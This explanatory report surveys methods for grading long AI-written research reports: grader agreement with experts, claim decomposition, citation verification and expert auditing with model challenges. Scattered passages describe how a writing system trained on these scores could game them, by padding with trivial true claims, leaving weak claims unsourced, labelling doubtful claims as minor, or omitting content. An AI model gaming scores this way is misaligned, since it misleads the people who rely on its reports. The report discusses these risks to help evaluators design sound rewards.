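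In one of the 33 mismatches with the rubric, the question was whether small language models learn to reason better through reinforcement learning or through distillation, which means learning from a larger model's outputs. The report that scored higher on the rubric earned 10 of the 18 available points, and the other earned 6. Most of the difference came from points about why distillation works better. All three graders preferred the lower-scoring report, which cited 32 different sources, some of them recent experiments. The higher-scoring report had 21 references, which repeatedly pointed to one older model and a blog post.

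The graders were wrong by the rubric, but they had sensible reasons for preferring the other report, and the rubric score doesn't settle which report was more accurate. A grader could get 100% on this benchmark and still be poor at noticing false claims. The benchmark also compares fairly short reports, mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or roughly two to ten pages.

### Agreement with experts

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, measured AI graders against experts' judgements. Their LongJudgeBench has 1,944 items from six datasets, including research reports, scientific surveys, systematic reviews and fiction. The texts average over 9,000 tokens. They tested eight model configurations as graders, with and without rubrics and references.

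The graders agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, and the best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67%. These figures understate the graders' accuracy because, when a grader scored reports one at a time, refusals to answer and texts too long for the model to read counted as mistakes, as did ties unless the experts had also scored the two reports equally. Even so, the figures are far below the 75% to 92% that general-purpose models achieved on pairs in DeepResearch RewardBench.

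Giving the graders a rubric raised their average accuracy on research reports, but by very different amounts. On 200 Chinese reports from DeepResearch Bench, it rose from 55% to 71%. On 640 newer documents in Chinese and English, with their original tables, figures and layout, it rose only from 42% to 48%. On the systematic reviews, where the experts judged medical insight, rubrics made the graders slightly worse.

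Chen and colleagues give two examples of Qwen3-Max rewarding answers that looked thorough. In the first, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general software instructions, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The second question asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a way for AI applications to exchange data with outside tools. The answer described a different technology with a similar name, but Qwen3-Max still gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

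In those two examples, the grader apparently lacked an expert's view of what the answer should contain. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of providing one. The study compared five AI graders with experts, who rated each of 45 research reports twice, and gave the AI graders more help one step at a time.

| What the grader received | Correlation with experts | Agreement on which report is better |
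|---|---|---|
| The report and a request for an overall judgement | 0.63 | 68% |
| Plus broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 77% |
| Plus 101 detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 76% |
| Plus experts' notes on what a report on this question should cover | 0.73 | 84% |
| Another expert, for comparison | 0.81 | 79% |

The 101 rubric items, which were the same for every question, didn't help. The notes helped, but for each question one expert had to write them and another had to review them. That is practical for DEER's 50 questions but would be expensive for the thousands a developer might use in training.

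DEER shows that a grader can agree with experts without measuring accuracy. Alongside the rubric, Han and colleagues ran an automated claim checker that compares a report's claims with the pages it cites. GPT-5.2 without web search beat OpenAI's deep research system on every dimension of the rubric, including the soundness of its analysis (6.21 against 5.33 out of 10). But it scored only 2.11 on the claim checker's measure of integrity, while the deep research system scored 6.97. A report written without search has few real pages to back it up, so the low score does not mean that most of its claims were false. Still, a developer who trained a system on the rubric alone would be rewarding it for not searching.

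People and models can also differ in how harshly they mark. Alexander had the seven models mark 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. GPT-6 Sol's totals were on average 48 points lower than the assistants', and Gemini 3.8 Flash's were 10 points lower. On the AI-written projects, six of the seven models largely agreed on which were better (correlations of 0.78 to 0.99), though their average marks differed widely. A grader's ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than its marks, which fits the finding that comparing pieces of work is better than scoring each one separately.

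### Whether automated graders prefer length

The evidence on whether automated graders favor length is mixed. Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and score across 800 reports that 16 systems wrote to answer DEER's 50 questions. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark of AI peer reviewing, found that models gave longer research papers higher scores.

Neither result isolates the effect of length. Longer papers may contain more experiments and deserve their higher scores. In DEER, a preference for length could be hidden if the longer reports were worse in other ways, such as by wandering from the question. The two graders also had different instructions. One was asked to review a paper, while the DEER grader had 101 rubric items and an expert's notes, which leave less room for a general impression. A trial like the one by Goldberg and colleagues, who padded peer reviews without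 improving them, would separate the effect of length from that of quality.

Other studies are only suggestive. Length or structure caused four of the 52 mistakes that Liu, Zhong and colleagues examined, but their benchmark was designed to keep lengths similar. Over two rounds of feedback and revision, the median paper in Alexander's projects grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300, and the average score rose from 59% to 76%. Much of the new text probably answered the graders' requests. A writing model trained on such grades would learn to add whatever the rubric covers, so its reports could get longer even if length itself didn't raise their grades.

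Chen and colleagues also examined whether graders become less accurate as texts get longer. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter of the texts to the longest for the newer research reports and the scientific surveys. It was highest in the second-shortest quarter for the older Chinese reports, and it didn't decline for fiction. So length alone doesn't determine how hard a text is to grade, but the decline in the newer reports suggests that graders may be less accurate on forty-page reports.

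### Judging research proposals

Some reports end by recommending what to study next, and a grader can't check such a recommendation against a source. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge such ideas by asking them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

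Newer models have not improved on this. In November 2026, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun with three of them. Two scored near 50% and one scored lower. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a score somewhat below 50% could easily be bad luck, and 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. On LongJudgeBench, without a rubric or reference, GPT-5.2 also did poorly, agreeing with experts less often than the much smaller Qwen3-32B did. A developer who replaces an old grader with a more capable model would therefore have to test the new one before trusting its grades.

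## Splitting a report into checkable claims

Claim decomposition means splitting a report into a list of separate claims, each short enough to check without reading the rest of the report. The score is then usually the share of claims found to be accurate. This ties the grade to accuracy much more closely than an overall impression does, but it also makes the grade depend on the list, because claims left off it go unchecked and claims reworded in the process can get the wrong verdict.

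### One paragraph, step by step

Here is an invented paragraph from a report on home monitoring, with its sentences numbered.

> (1) Home monitoring is an exciting development for rural medicine. (2) In 2024 the Harland trial gave monitors to 600 patients with heart failure, and hospital admissions among those over 70 fell by 18% (Source A). (3) They had no effect on deaths. (4) The monitors that the 600 patients received cost £240 each (Source B). (5) Since admissions fell by 18%, health services should give a monitor to everyone with heart failure.

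The extractor, usually a language model, first selects the statements that someone could check. It drops sentence 1, which is an opinion. Sentence 5 is a recommendation, but the extractor keeps the factual statement about admissions within it. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that answer financial questions, likewise excludes predictions, opinions and recommendations when extracting claims.

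Next, the extractor restores missing context. "They" in sentence 3 means the monitors, so the claim becomes "The monitors in the Harland trial had no effect on deaths." Some methods do this after splitting, but *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) does it before, which makes sense because a fragment has fewer clues than a whole sentence. If a sentence is still unclear in context, the model can mark it as ambiguous and extract nothing.

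The next step is to split the text into claims. *AgenticFinBench* allows only one value, event, source attribution or causal mechanism per claim, and requires a numerical claim to keep any unit, currency and period that the text gives. Sentence 2 therefore becomes three claims, about the date, the number of patients and the fall in admissions. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing AI answers to scientific papers, adds the rule that a claim must not include outside information.

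Removing duplicates takes some care. Sentence 4 repeats that 600 patients received monitors, so the extractor can safely merge the two mentions. Sentence 5 repeats the 18% from sentence 2 but drops the words "among those over 70", which makes it a different claim. Merging it with sentence 2 would remove the report's worst mistake from the list of claims to check.

Finally, the extractor links each claim to a source. Sentences 3 and 5 have no citation, but they continue the discussion of the trial, so the extractor links their claims to Source A.

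| Claim | From sentence | Source to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Harland trial took place in 2024. | 2 | A |
| 2. The Harland trial gave monitors to 600 patients with heart failure. | 2 and 4 | A |
| 3. In the Harland trial, hospital admissions among patients over 70 fell by 18%. | 2 | A |
| 4. The monitors in the Harland trial had no effect on deaths. | 3 | A, cited in sentence 2 |
| 5. The monitors in the Harland trial cost £240 each. | 4 | B |
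| 6. In the Harland trial, hospital admissions fell by 18%. | 5 | A, cited in sentence 2 |

Suppose Source A reports an 18% fall for patients over 70 and a 4% fall for patients of all ages. Claim 6 is then false and the other five are true, so the paragraph scores 83% even though the recommendation depends on claim 6.

### From biographies to open-ended answers

The method became popular with a 2023 study of short biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, observed that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on a sentence said little. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in a text $y$, the score is

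$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and Wikipedia supported 58% of those facts. Scoring this way means assuming that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. A research report on a disputed question may break all three.

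In 2024, Wei and others adapted the method for other topics in a system called SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search. After extracting the claims, SAFE rewrites them to clear up vague references and drops those that seem irrelevant to the question. The rewriting addresses a weakness in FActScore, which could produce a claim such as "His notable film credits include The Game" without identifying whose credits they were.

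Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted far too many claims, including "3.2 is a number", while its relevance check sometimes removed verifiable ones. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The extractor is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns as it extracts claims. It extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and only 0.03 from short stories, which is roughly the desired difference.

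Three people compared the lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. That probably overstates the difference, because Song and colleagues asked them to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which was VeriScore's main design goal. They also ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used VeriScore as its main measure of accuracy, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

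Even a good extractor can't make every claim atomic. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting this claim would lose the connection between the event and the precedent, which is what the sentence asserts.

### What long reports changed

A forty-page report of 16,000 words would contain about 3,600 atomic facts if it were as dense as ChatGPT's biographies. Research reports seem to be less dense, or at least people split them less finely. For the DEER benchmark, which includes the claim checker described earlier, Han and colleagues had evaluators extract every claim from two reports, and they found 728.

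In a report this long, a term may be explained many pages from where it appears, far outside VeriScore's window. Han and colleagues therefore give the extractor the entire report but ask it for claims from only 20 sentences at a time. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) does much the same, but with one section at a time.

Citations are harder to handle because writers don't repeat them after every sentence. DEER sorts claims into six types and sends three to the checker: claims with their own citation, claims that rely on a citation elsewhere in the same section, and claims that rely on one in an earlier section. The other three are recaps of the report's own content, statements that need no citation, and claims with no identifiable source.

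To find the missing citations, Han and colleagues use what they call back-tracking. For each sentence $s_i$, a model identifies the set $R(s_i)$ of earlier sentences that it depends on. If $C(s)$ is the set of citations in a sentence, the sources to check are

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

In one example, a report says that solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories and cites a source. The next sentence attributes this to layers of different semiconductors, and the next paragraph says that solar farms will need less land. Neither claim has its own citation, so the first citation applies to both. The report then says that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, but no earlier citation applies to that claim.

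In the evaluated reports, only 62.5% of the claims in the three checkable types had their own citation. Back-tracking raised the share that the checker could assess to about 91%. It sometimes picks the wrong source, and the checker will then usually find no support. A wrong link can therefore make a true claim look unsupported, but it is unlikely to let a false claim through.

A bigger gap is that DEER's factuality ratio excludes the hurricane claim because it has no identifiable source. A system trained on that ratio alone could improve its score by leaving its weakest claims unsourced. That would lower a separate DEER measure, the share of all claims that external evidence could support.

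*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a report into segments and extracts statements involving details such as numbers, dates, events, places and people. It searches the web for evidence on each statement, whether or not the report cites a source, and labels it Right, Wrong or Unknown. The score is the number of Right statements divided by the total. Manus scored highest of the nine commercial systems tested, at 82.3%. An Unknown lowers the score as much as a Wrong does, so a true claim counts against the report if evidence for it is hard to find online.

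This also checks something different from what DEER checks. KPMG's claim about a railway's use of AI could have been true even though the press release cited for it didn't mention AI. If so, a grader searching the web would have marked the claim Right and a grader checking the citation would have marked it unsupported, and a careful grader would want both results.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences as written instead of splitting them into claims, with the full report available as context. If any part of a sentence is contradicted, the whole sentence counts as contradicted. If no part is contradicted but any part is inconclusive, the sentence counts as inconclusive. This avoids errors from faulty splitting, but one wrong date fails a sentence that also contains three correct facts, which is the problem that led Min and colleagues to split sentences.

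### Where splitting goes wrong

Dropping a qualifier is probably the most damaging mistake. If the extractor shortens claim 3 to "Admissions fell by 18%", the checker will mark a careful statement false. The same mistake can also hide an error in the report. If the report had claimed an 18% fall "among patients of all ages" and the extractor had dropped those words, a checker who found the 18% figure in Source A might well have passed the claim.

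A wrongly resolved pronoun can create a claim that the report never made. In sentence 3, the last thing mentioned before "They" is a group of patients over 70, but the subject of the clause that mentions them is hospital admissions. An extractor that took "They" to mean hospital admissions would produce "Hospital admissions had no effect on deaths", which sounds like a plausible finding. The checker would then look for evidence of it.

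The extractor can also correct an error without anyone noticing. If a report says that Canberra is the capital of New Zealand, the extractor may record the claim as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by having the extractor copy claims exactly as written, however implausible. Exact copying conflicts somewhat with restoring context, which requires rewriting the claims.

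One way to catch altered claims is to compare every claim with the sentence it came from. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Most methods they tested rarely produced unsupported claims, but a method based on grammatical parsing turned a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

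That comparison can't reveal claims that the extractor missed. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews, compared several extractors on F1, which combines the share of claims a model finds with the share of its extracted claims that are right. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.707. Qwen's extracted claims were mostly right (a precision of 0.889), so its F1 score implies that it found only about 59% of the claims. *Peerify* used Qwen anyway, partly because it was cheaper. In DEER, the chosen extractor found about 91% of the claims that people had found, which would leave about 37 unchecked in a report with 400 claims.

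Trivial claims cause a problem even when the extractor handles them perfectly. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and 10 are false, for a score of 90%. If the writer adds 100 statements that nobody would dispute, such as the fact that heart failure is a medical condition, the score rises to 95% with the same 10 errors in place. With $T$ true claims, $F$ false ones and $n$ trivial additions, the score is

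$$\frac{T + n}{T + F + n}$$

which gets as close to 100% as the writer likes. Training on this score would reward padding in much the same way as graders who like length do. VeriScore also takes into account how many supported claims an answer contains, and the section on rewards discusses whether that helps.

The opposite problem is counting one error several times. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a single description into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best worldwide. If Longwood House were not a museum, that one mistake would make the last three claims false. The first claim is nearly worthless and almost guaranteed to be true. FActScore's annotators partly solved this problem by marking a fact as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported fact.

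Long reports also repeat themselves across sections. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measures this by having a model compare pairs of paragraphs and rate their overlap. It checks at most 30 pairs per report because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, and a report with 160 paragraphs has 12,720. It isn't obvious how to count an error that appears in the summary, the body and the conclusion, because it is one mistake but the repetition makes a reader more likely to believe it.

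### How much the score depends on the split

The same report can get different scores when graded by claim and by sentence. If a report has 100 sentences with four claims each, and 20 of the 400 claims are false, its claim score is 95%. Under DeepFact's rule, its sentence score is 80% if every false claim is in a different sentence, and 95% if they are all in the same five sentences.

Wanner and colleagues measured the effect of the splitting method using FActScore's biographies, written by 12 language models. They split the biographies in several ways and checked every version with the same automatic checker.

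| How they split the text | Claims per biography | Average score | Score for GPT-4's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| Prompt asking for as much splitting as possible | 32.9 | 34.9% | 56.1% |
| Prompt with less finely split examples | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| Prompt with examples based on Bertrand Russell's logic | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
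| Grammatical parser, with a model tidying the wording | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |

The parser, which often garbled the sentences, accounts for most of the range from 24% to 35%. The methods that prompted a language model stayed within about two points of each other on average, and within five for GPT-4, even though one produced more than twice as many claims as another. They also all ranked GPT-4 first and ChatGPT second, while the parser ranked GPT-4 third.

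A five-point difference still matters, because it exceeds the 3.7 points separating GPT-4 from ChatGPT under FActScore's own prompt. A developer can compare the scores of two reports split by the same method but shouldn't compare scores from different methods. Wanner and colleagues tested only biographies, and the more complicated sentences in research reports could well make the differences larger.

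The number of claims also affects how much each error lowers a report's score. Fan and colleagues extracted every claim with its cited source and found an average of 116.5 such pairs in Qwen's reports and 24.7 in Perplexity's, which were much shorter. Two unsupported pairs would lower an average Qwen report's score by less than two points and an average Perplexity report's by about eight.

### What no list of claims contains

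A list of claims drawn from a report can't include what the report left out. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by writing less. A drug review that omits every unfavourable trial can score 100%. To find omissions, the grader needs a separate list of what a good report on the question should cover. The experts' notes in DEER are one such list.

The list also loses the report's emphasis. A report could spend ten pages on the fall in admissions and half a sentence on the lack of any effect on deaths, yet each finding would appear on the list as one true claim.

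The list also loses the reasoning that connects the claims. Suppose the writer corrects sentence 5 to say, "Since admissions among those over 70 fell by 18%, health services should give a monitor to everyone with heart failure." The extractor merges the factual part of this sentence with claim 3, leaving five claims, all true. The paragraph scores 100%, but its recommendation still doesn't follow, because patients under 70 may not benefit.

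Some methods keep part of the reasoning when they split a report into claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* identifies relationships within a sentence before splitting it, and *AgenticFinBench* treats a statement that one thing caused another as a separate claim. This works when a grader can find the same relationship in a source. But a grader can't look up whether a particular trial justifies a particular recommendation, and has to judge the argument instead.

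### Weighting claims by importance

The equal weights in FActScore make the cost of a monitor count as much as the finding that the recommendation depends on. A natural fix is to give each claim a weight $w_i$ and compute

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ holds up and 0 if it doesn't.

Huang and colleagues use a five-level scale to choose which claims to check, and the same scale could supply the weights. Level 5 is a "backbone claim", whose removal would break the report's main argument. Level 4 is key evidence for a backbone claim, level 3 is secondary support, level 2 is minor context, and level 1 is irrelevant.

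In the Harland paragraph, claim 6 would be level 5. The findings on older patients and on deaths could be level 4, the cost level 3, and the date and number of patients level 2. With claim 6 false, the score drops from 83% to 75% if the levels are used as weights, and to 60% if each level counts twice as much as the one below. Whoever picks the weights therefore has a lot of influence over the grade.

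The writing system is a poor choice for rating the importance of each claim, because training would teach it to label its doubtful claims as minor. A grading model can do it cheaply, as the one behind the RACE score does when it sets the weights in its rubric, but it may judge a claim's importance by its prominence in the text. An expert would know that the result on deaths is important even though it takes up only six words. The person who asked the question knows what decision depends on the answer, and for a health service on a tight budget, the £240 figure might be the most important claim in the paragraph.

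## Checking a single claim

Suppose a report says that a drug cut deaths from heart failure by a fifth, and cites a trial. A checker can ask whether the trial exists, whether it found what the report says, and whether the claim is true given everything else known about the drug. The answers can differ. The claim could be true even if the trial doesn't exist, and the report could describe the trial accurately even if three larger trials have since found no benefit.

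Many published accuracy figures for research reports measure only whether the cited sources support the claims. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) points out that FACT, the citation measure in DeepResearch Bench, compares statements with the pages they cite, which can't establish that every claim is true or that a source is trustworthy. In *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, the checker searches the web to decide whether each claim is correct, and separately measures whether the claim agrees with its cited page. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model opens the cited page first and searches further only if it needs to. To save effort, it checks only claims that could affect the judgement of the report.

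### Does the source exist?

When the source is a web page, a program can easily check whether it exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten AI systems had cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed. They then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. They counted 3% to 13% of all addresses as invented, though some of these may be real pages that the archive never saved.

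Google's deep research system had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. This problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs the same test, so they could replace bad addresses before finishing an answer. The share of broken addresses fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The test was inconclusive for another 10–20%, mostly because websites block automated visitors or charge for access.

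### Does the source support the claim?

A working address can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, as with most of KPMG's accurate references. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured this with two grids that have a row for each statement in an answer and a column for each source. In the citation grid, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the support grid, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ actually supports statement $i$. Then

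$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

If an answer has seven citations and four of them support their statements, its citation accuracy is 57%. If the support grid has ten supporting pairs in total, the answer's citation thoroughness is four divided by ten, or 40%. Low citation thoroughness means that the answer omits many available citations that would have supported its statements.

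Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through public search and deep research systems in August 2025 and put citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. OpenAI's deep research system, using GPT-5, scored highest at 79.1%, while GPT-5's ordinary web search fell below the stated range at 31.4%. The paper gives two figures for Gemini's deep research system, 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. A language model filled in the support grid, and its verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with human verdicts on 100 test cases. The researchers did not evaluate whether the answers were right.

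Newer models have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, 11 of them from leading commercial developers. Those 11 produced working links at least 94% of the time, and over 80% of their citations led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will usually be reassured, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

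When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They suspect that a model with more pages to combine mixes up which fact came from which page. They tested only two models this way, but the result is worrying for a forty-page report, which takes a lot of searching.

### How reliable are automatic citation checkers?

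All these support rates depend on the language model that compares claims with pages. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in that role. They generated long reports on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of the cited claims. For example, one edited claim described the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum, but the textbook it cited, though relevant, defines the series as infinite.

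The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Each checker decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim, which makes 1,248 decisions. Six models proposed the correct answers and a person reviewed all of them, settling the 378 on which the models disagreed. The table gives each checker's F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of good citations accepted, $FP$ the number of bad ones accepted, and $FN$ the number of good ones rejected.

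| Checker | Cost per decision (cheapest = 1) | F1, relevance | F1, support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

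The margins of error for support all overlap, so paying 49 times as much did not clearly improve the results. The differences in relevance are real, but some probably come from the instructions, which didn't clearly separate relevance from support. Models disagreed most often about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

The F1 score also doesn't show what kind of mistake a checker makes. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have similar scores on support, but GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the good citations and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, had support. These figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted roughly 71 bad citations and GPT-OSS-120B only about 12. If used as a reward, GPT-OSS-120B would penalize many good citations, while GPT-5.4-mini would let more bad ones through.

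Leung and colleagues found that the checkers caught, on average, at least 86% of each type of planted error, and conclude that rejecting good citations is the bigger problem. If the same is true of the model that Onweller and colleagues used, their support rates of 39% to 77% are somewhat too low. But the test used only one document, and its creators designed it to be difficult.

### Is the claim true?

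A checker who has read the cited page still doesn't know whether the page is out of date, disputed or unrepresentative. DeepFact (Huang et al.), which introduced the sentence-by-sentence grading described earlier, therefore counts a sentence as supported only if sources cover every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any of it.

Checking a single claim can take some investigation. One report in the study said that the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of its US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert found that the trial wasn't due to finish until December 2025 and that the cited press release didn't mention it. Other studies had reported similar preferences, so a checker who searched only for the general idea might have accepted the claim.

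To measure how well people do this, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. All had published as first author and reviewed papers in their area. Each expert wrote six research questions on topics they knew well, and three deep research systems wrote reports on them. The expert then chose one report from each system, picking those they felt most confident checking. The test used 15 reports, which implies only five experts with three reports each.

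The experts judged about 40 sentences per report. The selection favoured claims that mattered to the report's argument and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the experts knew they had to pass hidden tests to be paid in full.

Those tests were known-answer claims, whose truth the researchers had already established, mixed in with the ordinary sentences. To make a false one, the researchers took a real sentence from a report, changed a detail, and confirmed that the change had made it wrong. That is much easier than finding out whether an arbitrary sentence is true. They modelled the changes on mistakes they had seen AI systems make:

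- They swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, so that each paper got credit for the other's result.
- They turned "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells into one per 300.
- Where a report called perseverance one of several factors in language learners' listening scores, they made it the primary factor.

For the true claims, they picked narrow sentences with citations, such as a single statistic. A language model compared each one with its source, and a person then confirmed the match.

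### What the 60.8% means

Working alone, the experts correctly judged 87 of the 143 known-answer claims (60.8%), though they had been confident in their verdicts. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the official answers, so a faulty answer key doesn't explain the result.

The experts' score of 60.8% is slightly better than tossing a coin, but well below the 84% they would have scored by answering "unsupported" every time. The design called for four false claims to every true one, and 120 of the 143 were false. The experts didn't know this, and the same strategy would have failed on the ordinary sentences, 73% of which were supported.

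The score does show that experts miss a lot of errors. They made 56 mistakes, and at most 23 of those could have been true claims they rejected, because there were only 23 true claims. The other 33 or more were false claims they accepted. So they missed at least 28% of the planted errors, and as many as 47% if they made no mistakes on the true claims. They were working in their own fields, on reports they had chosen, with money at stake.

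An expert who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would score about 61% on the hidden set but about 87% on the ordinary sentences, assuming that natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. A score of 61% on the hidden set therefore doesn't show that experts are wrong about 39% of everything they check. But a grader who is right 87% of the time and misses nearly half the errors isn't much use for training a system to make fewer of them.

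More time might have helped, but these judgements weren't rushed like the three-minute decisions in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Experts spent over 400 hours on the full benchmark of 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim including later rounds.

### Letting a model dispute the verdict

Huang and colleagues then had AI models challenge the experts, using a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

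1. The benchmark stores a current verdict on each claim, starting with the expert's own.
2. A model checks the same claims independently.
3. Wherever the model disagrees with the current verdict, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
4. The expert compares the two cases and accepts the model's only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
5. Accepted verdicts replace the old ones, and the researchers score the model against the revised list.

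They did this three times, with a stronger checker each time. They told the experts that both the models' verdicts and the experts' own contained mistakes, but not how good the models were. Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. At least 33 of the 120 planted errors got through at the start, and at most 13 did by the end.

The next table shows who corrected or misled whom. Its totals match the first of the three audits.

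| Expert at first | Model | Expert after the audit | What happened | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model corrected the expert | 32 (22.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The expert rejected a good correction | 8 (5.6%) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The expert resisted a bad correction | 19 (13.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model misled the expert | 4 (2.8%) |
| Right | Right | Right | Both were right throughout | 64 (44.8%) |
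| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both were wrong throughout | 16 (11.2%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The expert learned from a wrong model | 0 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The expert abandoned a shared right answer | 0 |

Working alone, the model judged 73% of these claims correctly and the experts 61%. The audited verdicts were 80% correct, so the experts added something the model lacked. The experts settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly, and they were about equally good at accepting correct challenges (32 of 40) and rejecting mistaken ones (19 of 23).

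The two zeros mean less than they seem to. If a claim can only be supported or unsupported, an expert and a model who are both wrong must agree, so no dispute prompts anyone to check again. The procedure's main weakness is that it can't find errors the expert and the model share, as happened with 16 claims. Some of the improvement may also have come from the experts reviewing the same claims again in every round.

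A wrong model misled the experts only four times, which is encouraging because people in other research did worse. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people checking facts relied too much on AI explanations, including wrong ones. The kind of explanation may matter. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who saw explanations that pointed to specific parts of the evidence were no more likely to follow bad advice than people who saw no explanation. Those participants were crowdworkers, while DeepFact's experts also knew the subject and were told to compare evidence.

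Expert time is expensive, so Huang and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the experts had ruled on only a random share of the disputes and left the other verdicts unchanged.

| Share of disputes audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

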